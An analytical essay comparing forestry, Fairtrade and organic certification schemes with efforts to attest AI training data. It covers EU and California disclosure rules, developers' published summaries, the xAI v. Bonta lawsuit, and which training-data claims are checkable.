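# Lessons from forestry, fair-trade and organic certification for attesting AI training data

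## How certification schemes work and how a model's training data is assembled

In sustainability certification, an independent organisation inspects producers against a published standard and allows those who pass to use a label. The best-known schemes cover forestry (the Forest Stewardship Council, or FSC), trade with farmers and workers in poorer countries (Fairtrade) and organic farming. Each certifies how a product was produced, which a buyer generally cannot tell by looking at it.

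Large AI models raise a similar problem. The models behind chatbots learn from an enormous collection of text, images and other material, known as training data. Publishers want to know whether it includes their work, users whether it includes their conversations, and regulators whether the developer had the right to use the material. None of them can easily find out from the finished model. Some laws now require developers to publish information about their training data, and some proposals would have outsiders check it. Forestry and food schemes have done this kind of checking for decades, with many failures, and their experience can help show what works.

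### Credence attributes

Economists sort goods by when a buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. How a logging company felled a tree is a credence attribute of a table made from the wood.

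Much of the research concerns repairs and medicine, where the seller also diagnoses what the buyer needs. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reviews this work and cites a Swiss finding that suggests buyers are right to worry. The average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. The paper also shows that a market can keep sellers honest without outside help under certain conditions, one of which is that either the buyer can verify what was supplied or the seller is liable when the result is inadequate. Neither protects a person buying a table, because she cannot verify the logging, and a table made with wood from a badly managed forest works as well as any other.

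Suppose ordinary planks cost 100 euros to produce and planks from a well-managed forest cost 110, while buyers value them at 100 and 125 euros respectively. All sellers claim good management, and a share *p* of the claims is true. A sensible buyer then offers 100 + 25*p* euros. Honest sellers cover their costs only if *p* is at least 0.4, but dishonest sellers make money at any *p* above zero. False claims therefore multiply until honest sellers leave the market, and the better planks disappear even though buyers would have paid for them. Wine buyers would eventually taste the difference and go elsewhere, but plank buyers cannot tell from the wood how the forest was managed.

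A third party can break this pattern by inspecting the forest itself, where the attribute is visible. But this works only if buyers have better reason to trust the inspector than the seller, and they cannot see the quality of an inspection either. The audit is therefore also a credence good, which is largely why certification schemes have so many layers.

### The parts of a scheme

In a certification scheme, the scheme owner writes the standard and owns the label. Certifiers, which are firms or agencies, send auditors to producers and issue certificates to those that meet the standard. An accreditation body licenses the certifiers and checks their work. Certified producers may sell their goods under the label.

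Wood may pass through a sawmill, a trader, a factory and a wholesaler between the forest and a furniture shop, and any of them could mix in other wood. Most schemes therefore add a second standard for the chain of custody, the documented path of the material from its origin through every owner to the final product. The Accountability Framework initiative's *Uses of Certification in Responsible Sourcing* (2025), a draft guide for companies that buy farm and forest commodities, has buyers assess the production standard and the chain of custody separately, along with the rigour of the system around them. A strict farm standard is of little use to a buyer if the chain-of-custody rules allow unlimited mixing.

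The guide also warns against reading too much into a certificate. Under some standards, a producer does not automatically lose its certificate when an auditor finds child labour, but must remedy the situation without further harming the children. There may be good reasons for this rule, but a shopper who takes the label to mean "no child labour" has misunderstood it. A certificate confirms that a producer meets the standard as written, so its value depends on the standard's wording.

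### Forestry, Fairtrade and organic

According to FSC's *Our History*, environmentalists, businesses and community leaders founded FSC after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio produced no agreement to stop deforestation. The founding assembly met in Toronto in 1993, with 130 delegates from 26 countries by FSC's count, and the legal entity was established in Mexico in 1994. An early account by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) describes a plan to accredit certifiers, and FSC was then in talks with all four major forest certifiers in operation. FSC still issues no certificates itself, according to its *Accreditation* page. Since 2005 a separate body, Assurance Services International (ASI), has handled accreditation. FSC (2026) describes ASI's job as overseeing certifiers and investigating threats to the system's integrity. Over 1,200 members govern FSC through environmental,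 social and economic chambers.

By the end of 2025 the scheme covered 171.4 million hectares of forest, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It had 1,678 forest management certificates and 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates, about forty times as many. Most of the companies that auditors visit are processors and traders, often far from the forests. The Asia-Pacific region, for example, has 57% of the chain-of-custody certificates but only about 8% of the certified forest.

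Fairtrade began in 1988 with a Dutch coffee label, Max Havelaar, and in 1997 national labels from several countries joined to form what is now Fairtrade International. It sets the standards, while national organisations license the mark to brands. Fairtrade International's 2025 annual report, *Fairness first*, reports almost 2 million farmers and workers in the system across 68 countries, three quarters of them in Africa. FSC has many competing certifiers, but Fairtrade relies chiefly on FLOCERT, which Fairtrade International owns. FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance Rules Guidelines* (2025) make it responsible for defining the whole approach to assurance. Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, provides an outside check by accrediting FLOCERT under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products (*Annex to the Accreditation Certificate D-ZE-14408-01-00*,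 2022).

Private organic labels existed long before organic laws, but governments now own the two largest schemes. The US Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990, and the detailed rules took full effect in 2002. The Department of Agriculture writes the standard and accredits the certifiers. The European Union adopted its first organic regulation in 1991 and has applied the current one since 2022. Member states oversee the checks, which most delegate to private certifiers. A few, such as Denmark, use public inspectors.

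In 2024, the world had 98.9 million hectares of organic farmland and 4.8 million organic producers, and organic retail sales reached 145 billion euros, according to *Global organic market hits all-time high in 2024* (2026) by the Swiss-based research institute FiBL. The American market accounted for 60.4 billion euros of those sales. European sales, including those in non-EU countries such as Switzerland, were 58.7 billion euros, according to Natural Newsdesk's *Organic retail sales in Europe rose to €58.7bn in 2024* (2026), which also uses FiBL data.

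| | FSC | Fairtrade | US organic | EU organic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | FSC, a membership organisation | Fairtrade International | Department of Agriculture | European Union |
| Standard | Principles and Criteria, plus a chain-of-custody standard | Standards for producers and for traders | Federal regulations | EU regulation |
| Certifier | Competing independent certifiers | FLOCERT | Private firms and state agencies | Private certifiers or public authorities |
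| Accreditation body | ASI | DAkkS | Department of Agriculture | National accreditation bodies, for private certifiers |
| Label | Tick-and-tree logo | FAIRTRADE Mark | USDA Organic seal | Green leaf |
| Start | 1993 | 1988 | Law in 1990, full rules in 2002 | 1991 |

Most of the money for certification comes from the companies under audit. Under FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Certification Fees* (2026), a coffee cooperative with 200 members that also sells honey and runs one processing plant pays 2,660 euros a year, after a one-off application fee of 612 euros. Traders pay a standard base fee of 2,310 or 3,338 euros, depending on their role and record. Brands that print the mark on their packaging pay a separate licence fee to a national Fairtrade organisation, which passes a percentage on to Fairtrade International. These payments supplied 80% of Fairtrade International's income in 2025.

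In forestry, the certificate holder pays its certifier, and the certifier pays FSC a fee that depends on who its clients are. For a processor or trader, FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2023) sets a base amount for each size class, plus a charge on turnover above the bottom of the class, counting all the company's forest products, certified or not. In a notice to certifiers, *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025), FSC raised the fee by 5.7% from January 2026 and asked them to adjust their own prices accordingly. Organic certifiers in the United States, and private ones in Europe, likewise charge the farms and processors they inspect, so in nearly every case the auditor's income comes from the companies it audits.

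### From web pages to a trained model

Training data also has a supply chain. Northmere, a fictional developer used here as an example, has built a large language model trained on 20 trillion tokens. A token is the unit in which developers count text, about three quarters of an English word, so the model processed the equivalent of about 15 trillion words. The total includes repeats, so a passage processed four times is counted four times.

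| Source | Tokens processed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled from the web | 12 trillion | 60% |
| Licensed | 4 trillion | 20% |
| Synthetic | 3 trillion | 15% |
| From users | 1 trillion | 5% |

Crawling supplies the largest part of a model's training data. A crawler starts from a list of web addresses, downloads each page, extracts the links and follows them. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay out, but a crawler can ignore it. A developer can run its own crawler or start from a public archive such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of billions of pages. If it uses an archive, someone else has already made the first decisions about what to collect, much as a furniture factory buys wood from a sawmill that chose the forest.

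Licensed data comes under contract from publishers, news agencies, forums and other owners. User data is what people type or upload when they use the developer's products, plus feedback such as a thumbs-up on an answer. Whether a developer may train on user data usually depends on account settings and terms of service, which change over time.

Synthetic data is training text written by another model or by an earlier version of the model being trained. Examples include worked solutions to mathematics problems and crawled pages rewritten in a cleaner style. Its origin is hard to describe because the model that wrote it had training data of its own. Northmere generated its 3 trillion synthetic tokens itself, but some of that text may closely paraphrase a page that Northmere would have needed a licence to use.

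The developer then filters the raw collection. Software strips out menus and advertising, identifies the language, and discards spam, some personal information and pages from blocked sites. Other programs score the remaining text for quality. Developers commonly discard most of what they crawled at this stage, so a list of everything they collected is a poor guide to what the model learned from.

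The developer then removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method called MinHash breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and estimates what fraction of the distinct runs in two documents appear in both. If that fraction exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen, the software keeps one document and deletes the other. This routine engineering step matters a great deal to anyone tracing the data's origins. Suppose Northmere licensed a newspaper's archive and also crawled dozens of sites that had copied the same articles. Whether an article is recorded as licensed or crawled will depend on which copy survives.

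Developers then mix the surviving text. They assign each source a share of the training run that need not match its size, because some sources are more useful for training than others, and they repeat smaller sources to fill their shares. The average number of times the model processes a source is the source's share multiplied by the total tokens processed, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the source. If Northmere held 1 trillion distinct licensed tokens and gave them a 20% share of a 20-trillion-token run, the model would process each one four times on average. Northmere could then truthfully say that a fifth of its training tokens came under licence, but the licensed share of the distinct text could be considerably less than a fifth if it repeated its other sources less often.

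In pre-training, the longest stage for most models, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. After each batch, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions or more) that determine its behaviour, to make the correct tokens more likely. Later training turns the result into a usable product. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the software adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. The data for this later training is usually smaller in volume but has a large effect on behaviour. Some of it doesn't exist until training is under way, because the model learns from text it generates itself. An account of training data that covers only pre-training omits the data from these later stages.

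### Disclosure, attestation and certification

Northmere could report on its data through disclosure, attestation or certification. If it states on a public page that 4 trillion of its tokens came under licence, it has made a disclosure, whether or not anyone checks the figure. If an executive signs that statement and supplies evidence that another party can check, such as contracts and token counts, Northmere has made an attestation. Certification requires a third party to examine the evidence and confirm in writing that Northmere meets a published standard.

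People often use these words loosely, but their meanings differ considerably. A long, detailed disclosure may contain nothing an outsider could verify. A signed statement about a single source may be easy to test if the contract is attached. Certification is only as strong as the standard and the examination behind it. For example, a certifier could truthfully confirm that Northmere has a written policy on data sourcing without opening any of its files.

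### Why sustainability schemes are the better model

Matus and Veale argue in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning* (2021; final version in *Regulation & Governance*, 2022) that the most prominent early efforts to certify AI followed the wrong precedent. Bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) modelled these efforts on networking standards, the technical rules that allow devices to work together.

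A manufacturer follows a networking standard because its device could not otherwise join the network, so the standard needs little other enforcement. Matus and Veale see no similar incentive to comply with standards on the machine learning issues that concern policymakers. A model trained on pirated books, unlike a wireless router that ignores the Wi-Fi standard, still works well, and may work better than one trained without them.

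Sustainability schemes developed around attributes that nobody can see in the product, known as credence properties. Matus and Veale count how data is collected and the carbon emissions of training among the credence properties of machine learning. They also find that supply chains in both sustainability and machine learning are fragmented, depend on scattered networks of labour and tend to concentrate the gains at the centre.

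The argument is persuasive for training data, but it concerns incentives and does not make standards bodies irrelevant. Even FLOCERT, which is clearly a sustainability certifier, works under an ISO standard. The similarity to sustainability certification also does not guarantee that certifying training data would succeed. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, draws on sustainability schemes among others and notes that some of them failed to achieve impact because users did not recognise them. The unit also points out that a product under constant revision is hard to certify, and that the more detailed the certificate, the sooner it may go out of date. Timber does not pose this difficulty because a plank stays as it was when the auditor saw it, but Northmere might retrain its model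 on new user data next month.

### How data differs from timber and coffee

Another basic difference between data and certified goods is that data costs almost nothing to copy. A forest owner who sells a log no longer has it, and a sawmill cannot honestly sell more certified planks than its certified logs would yield. Many checks in forestry and farming rely on these limits. A newspaper, however, can license the same archive to ten developers, and each can train on it repeatedly, so comparing the quantity bought with the quantity used is much less informative. Copying also helps auditors, who can keep an exact duplicate of a dataset and examine it years later, which they could not do with a coffee crop.

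A log also comes from one place, while an article can be on its publisher's site, in a licensed archive, on a page that copied it without permission and in a conversation where a user pasted it, all at once. "Licensed" and "crawled" therefore describe how a developer obtained a copy, and the same text can fall under both. If Northmere promised to exclude a publisher's work, blocking the publisher's own website would not be enough.

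FSC's certifiers share tens of thousands of certificates, so most can lose a client without serious financial harm. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, and a firm that audited them might depend on two or three for most of its income. It would also have few comparable cases to show what normal records look like.

Finally, training transforms its input far more thoroughly than a sawmill or a coffee roaster does. A laboratory can identify the species of wood in a table or test an apple for pesticide residues, and a mill has a typical yield of planks per log. A model is a set of weights, and the developer fixes their number in advance, whether the model then trains on 2 trillion tokens or 20 trillion. Models memorise some passages and can sometimes reproduce them, which gives an outside tester some evidence of what the training data contained. But no separate portion of the weights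 comes from the licensed archive, and no known conversion factor would let an auditor calculate from Northmere's finished model that it was trained on 4 trillion licensed tokens.

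## What the law requires developers to publish and what they have published

Outsiders can learn little about training data from a finished model, so lawmakers have turned to the developers. The European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Japan issued a non-binding code in August 2026. Britain has not created a duty to publish either. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on, among other things, how developers disclose their use of copyright works, and ministers are still reviewing input transparency, meaning openness about the material that goes into a model.

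The European and Californian laws require disclosure but not attestation, since neither makes the developer supply evidence for what it publishes.

### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Developers must use the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which also gives the rules for completing it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, issued the form in July 2025.

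The first part identifies the developer, the model, the date it reached the EU market and any earlier model it was built from. The developer then ticks a size band for each type of material. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the largest dataset in the middle band could be ten thousand times the size of the smallest. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

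The second part covers sources, and the detail required varies a lot from one source to another:

- **Public datasets.** These are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download free, such as Common Crawl. The developer must name and link to each "large" one, defined as more than 3% of all the public data of that type it used. It describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data.** The developer says whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and for what type of material. It need not name the rightsholders or give an amount.
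- **Other private datasets.** The developer names the main ones only if their use is already publicly known.
- **Crawled data.** If the developer ran a crawler or hired someone to do so, it must name the crawler and describe its purpose and behaviour, including whether it respected robots.txt and paywalls. It gives the months of collection and describes the sites. It also lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
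- **User data.** The developer says whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products.
- **Synthetic data.** The developer names any model on the market that generated training data, and gives some information about any other model it used for this.
- **Anything else**, such as scanned books or answers written by hired staff, goes in a short description.

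In the last part, developers must describe how they found and respected copyright opt-outs, because EU copyright law generally allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content.

The summary must cover every stage of training, including those after pre-training. A developer that further trains the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission deliberately did not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, which it regards as commercially sensitive. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form correctly and fine it if it has not, but the Office will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

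### Northmere's summary

Suppose Northmere collected 7 trillion of its 12 trillion web tokens with its own crawler and took the other 5 trillion from public datasets, and that it used all this text only once. Its form might look like this:

| Field | Northmere's entry | What it need not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Size of text data | More than 10 trillion tokens | The figure itself |
| Latest data | March 2026 | The age of most of the text |
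| Public datasets | Common Crawl and any others over 150 billion tokens, with links | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes, text | Licensors, quantities and terms |
| Other private datasets | None | – |
| Crawler | NorthmereBot, January 2023 to March 2026; respects robots.txt; list of domains attached | Pages, individual works and 90% of the domains |
| User data | Yes, from its chat assistant | How many users or conversations |
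| Synthetic data | Yes, from an earlier Northmere model on the EU market | Quantity and prompts |
| Other sources | Answers and ratings from hired staff | Quantity |
| Opt-outs | Checks robots.txt before crawling | How many sites opted out |
| Illegal content | Blocklists and automatic classifiers | What it removed |

The disclosure includes none of the four quantities in Northmere's records. Northmere obtained 4 trillion tokens under licence, but a rival that licensed a single magazine and crawled the rest of its data would tick the same box. Northmere would also tick it if it cut the licensed share from 20% to 1% in its next model.

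The 3% rule allows developers to leave large datasets unnamed. Three per cent of Northmere's 5 trillion public tokens is 150 billion tokens, or about 112 billion words. Northmere could therefore train on a public collection of a million novels of 100,000 words each without naming it. If Northmere had used forty public datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5% of the total, and Northmere would not have to name any of them.

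The domain list is the most useful part for website owners. If text from 20 million domains survived Northmere's filtering, the list would have 2 million entries, which an owner could search. Finding a site there would confirm that Northmere had trained on something from it, but not which pages. A site's absence would prove very little, because the site might be too small to make the list, or another site might have copied its articles. Northmere might also have got the pages through Common Crawl, and developers don't have to list the domains inside a public dataset. A developer that relied entirely on Common Crawl could therefore publish much less about its web data than one that ran its own crawler, even if both ended up with the same pages.

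As a partial remedy, the Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list.

### What developers have filed in Europe

Few developers published training-content summaries at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched developers' websites, model repositories and technical reports in January 2026. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, covering Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss public project Apertus, the Polish project Bielik and the image model Bria 3.2. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 but were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as the required summary.

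The researchers divided the form into 242 small tests, such as whether the developer had given a contact address, and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They gave more weight to the important fields and combined the results into separate scores for transparency and usefulness. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft's answer on whether it had used public data was that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

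These scores measure how well a developer completed the form. The researchers couldn't check whether the answers were true because they had no access to the training data. A developer loses no points for sections that don't apply, so one that answers "no" to a question about user data can get full marks for that section whether or not the answer is honest. Bria scored 95% for usefulness partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the form requires very little information.

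By July 2026 some of the largest developers had published training-data summaries. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, counted eleven models from seven providers: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Apertus, Bielik and Hugging Face. Adding Bria and two OpenAI summaries that the count leaves out, for GPT-5.2 (dated 30 July) and GPT-6 Astra (dated 2 September), gives at least fourteen models from eight providers. The true number could well be higher, because nobody keeps an official list. Maynard found some of the summaries by working backwards from academic research, and had to extract the one for SmolLM3 from the source code of a web app.

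The size bands already give little information about the largest models. Google, Meta and OpenAI report more than 10 trillion text tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, Muse Spark and GPT-5.5, but SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same band. Of the text models whose bands Maynard discusses, only Bielik is in the middle band. A model trained on 12 trillion tokens would be in the same band as one trained on 50 trillion.

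Some of the yes-or-no answers are more informative. Every developer in the count reported using public datasets. OpenAI and Meta said they had also trained on user data, while Apertus, Bielik and Hugging Face said they had not. OpenAI specified that it meant data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. Users of these products would have reason to care about the answer, and they can find it in the same place on every developer's form. The summaries also show which models were trained on images, audio and video as well as text. The template requires developers to name large public datasets and list their top domains, so Maynard overstates its gaps in describing it as requiring no dataset names.

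OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, and that the types and quantities of data it reports apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several models only if their summaries would be identical, and it expects the developer to specify each model covered. Because OpenAI's statement is open-ended, it is hard to know whether a later release used new data, at least until OpenAI publishes an update.

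### Models released without a summary

In December 2025 the European think tank Open Future complained that major developers were ignoring the new duty. Its paper *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the data used to train GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3 series. Each passage was a few lines long and named no datasets. All three models had reached the EU market after 2 August 2025, and all three companies had signed a code of practice that commits them to publishing the summary.

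Later filings have addressed only part of the complaint. Google has published a summary for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI has published summaries for several newer models, but Maynard's count does not include GPT-5. The GPT-5.2 summary does not cover it, because OpenAI presents GPT-5.2 as separate from earlier models. Mistral had still not filed by July 2026, nor had Anthropic or xAI.

Maynard attributes most of the missing summaries to the extra time allowed for older models. Developers must publish a new model's summary by the time it reaches the market, so the extra time can't explain the missing summaries for Mistral's 3 series (December 2025) or Anthropic's Fable 5 (June 2026).

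Open Future suggested that companies were delaying because the AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July. These dates fit Open Future's explanation but do not prove it. In January, OpenAI and Google had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

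### California's twelve topics

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post documentation about its training data on their website. The law covers systems released since 2022, and new versions that a developer has substantially modified. It exempts some systems used only for security, aviation or national defence. There is no standard form. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" that covers twelve topics, which overlap only partly with the EU template:

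| Topic in AB 2013 | Closest part of the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; top crawled domains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | Size bands |
| 4. Types of data points | Types of content |
| 5. Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent | No direct question |
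| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes or no for commercial licences |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Yes or no for user data only |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Opt-outs and illegal content only |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | Crawling dates; latest collection date |
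| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes or no, with details of the models used |

As written, California's law requires more than the EU template on several points. Its first topic covers the owners of datasets, and its wording does not exclude licensors, whom the EU template allows a developer to leave unnamed. But the law requires a "high-level" summary without defining the term, so a developer can mention all twelve topics and still disclose little.

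OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data obtained through partners, information from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. Apart from the synthetic data, this list is nearly word for word what the company had already written about GPT-5 in the passage that Open Future criticised. The summary gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens", which could mean 3 trillion or 90 trillion. It also covers OpenAI's systems as a group, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model. It does provide some new information, such as that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018.

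Other developers have taken a similar approach. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) covers the topics in order, which makes it easier to read, but under sources and owners it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many companies appeared to have been waiting for the biggest developers to publish, and would probably base their own statements on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the first vague statements may have set the standard for the rest.

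Copyright lawsuits give many developers a reason besides competition to be vague, because a detailed list of sources could help the people suing them (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose. In its December 2025 results, training data remained one of the most opaque areas, especially how developers acquired it.

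Orr doubts that more detailed lists would solve the problem, because they would not explain why a developer chose some data and rejected other data. A crawler's rules for choosing pages, for instance, can favour older English-language sites from established institutions. The criticism is fair if the aim is to understand a model's biases, but a more detailed list would greatly help an illustrator who only wants to know whether a company used her drawings.

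### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a short disclosure as a precaution. It then asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

The company's main argument was about property. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this can protect trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. A trade secret is valuable only while it stays secret, so xAI argued that forcing it to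 publish this information would destroy the property altogether. In its example, most developers might take court rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that found a less obvious source could gain an advantage, which it would lose if rivals learned where to look.

xAI also argued that the law violated its right to free speech by forcing it to publish statements it would prefer not to make. Courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to many laws of this kind. In xAI's view AB 2013 would fail even an easier test, because consumers want to know how well a model performs and only competitors could make use of the details of its datasets. Finally, it argued that the law was too vague to follow, since it does not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a summary must be.

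Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms rather than its own secrets. The company had conceded that many developers use overlapping data, and had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods unusual. Open Future had similarly argued about the EU rules that the major developers all train on much the same public material, so their domain lists would look almost identical and reveal no real secrets. This is plausible for web pages but less convincing for licensed archives or for the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources.

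On free speech, the judge found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries it requires give people information about a product they might use. Courts apply a less strict test to such laws, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes passages of the ruling. The judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use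 or that the law demanded too much. On whether the law is too vague, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without any apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July the state replied that the law only requires facts that help people choose between products, which it called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also argued that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in support of the law. In September xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what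 data to collect.

Much of the dispute depends on how detailed a summary has to be. California's case is strongest if the law requires very little detail, because a statement like OpenAI's is unlikely to expose a secret. But the less a summary contains, the harder it is to show that it helps consumers. If the state wins on this basis, developers could comply with the law by publishing statements that are nearly impossible to check.

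The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The court is considering only whether to block enforcement for now, and the trial judge has paused the rest of the case until it rules. Developers must still publish their summaries.

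xAI wants the courts to apply the lenient test for compelled factual disclosures only to rules that prevent misleading advertising, or at most to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that a ruling that adopted this reasoning would cast doubt on other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and could affect disclosure rules well outside AI.

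## Wording a training-data claim so that it can be checked

Organic rules govern how a farmer grows a crop, so most of the evidence for an organic claim is on the farm. A clean laboratory test for pesticide residues does not prove that an apple is organic, because a conventional grower may have used a spray that broke down before harvest or a synthetic fertiliser that the test does not detect. A detected residue is stronger evidence that the apple is not organic, but it may have drifted over from a neighbour's field. "This apple has no detectable pesticide residue" is a different claim, and a laboratory can settle it without knowing anything about the farm.

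Fairtrade also makes claims about the terms of trade. For many products, its standards require buyers to pay at least a minimum price, even when the market price is lower, plus a premium for the farmers' or workers' organisation to spend. Testing the coffee cannot show whether the buyer paid, but invoices and bank records can, and the cooperative knows what it received and can dispute a false claim. Similarly, inspecting training data cannot show how the people who labelled it were treated. Fairwork, a non-profit, now offers certification of data labellers' working conditions, and it cannot certify a supplier without access to the company and contact with its workers.

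AI developers make claims both about process, such as "We removed personal information before training", and about terms of trade, such as "we paid publishers for their archives". The wording of either kind of claim determines what evidence could disprove it, and some wording makes it impossible to disprove. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google's statement under California's disclosure law that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Because of the word "may", the statement would be true whether Google had used a million copyrighted books or none. The paper describes a similar response to American rules on sesame, an allergen. More food companies began to list it as an ingredient because they were unlikely to be penalised for over-reporting.

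Marketing claims are often vaguer still. In *Guilt-free AI?*, McEvoy (2026) found words like "ethics" and "responsibility" throughout the publicity of AI music companies, including Suno, which had previously admitted training its early models on vast amounts of music taken from the internet without permission. An EU directive against false social and environmental claims took effect on 27 September 2026 and includes criteria for sustainability labels, according to Fair Trade Certified, an American label separate from Fairtrade International. It is unclear whether "ethically trained" would count as a social claim.

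### Six kinds of claim

Most statements about training data fall into one of six kinds, and the evidence that would settle them differs a great deal:

| The developer's claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| We trained on this item | The item appears in the records of the training run | A search of all the training data does not find it | An auditor with the data; sometimes an outsider, if the model recites long passages |
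| We did not train on this item | A search of all the training data finds neither the item nor a close copy | One copy | An auditor with the data; sometimes the rightsholder |
| The rightsholder agreed | A contract that covers AI training, and proof that the signer held the rights | A denial from the true rightsholder, or a contract that excludes training | The rightsholder, if it knows about the use; an auditor with the contracts |
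| We ran this filter | A repeat run on the stored raw data gives the same result | The training data contains material the filter should have removed | An auditor with the data and the filter's code |
| This list of sources is complete | Everything the training run processed traces back to the list | One unlisted source | Staff; an auditor with full records of the run; an outsider only by luck |
| The data is safe | Nothing, until someone defines "safe" | Depends on the definition | Nobody, from the data alone |

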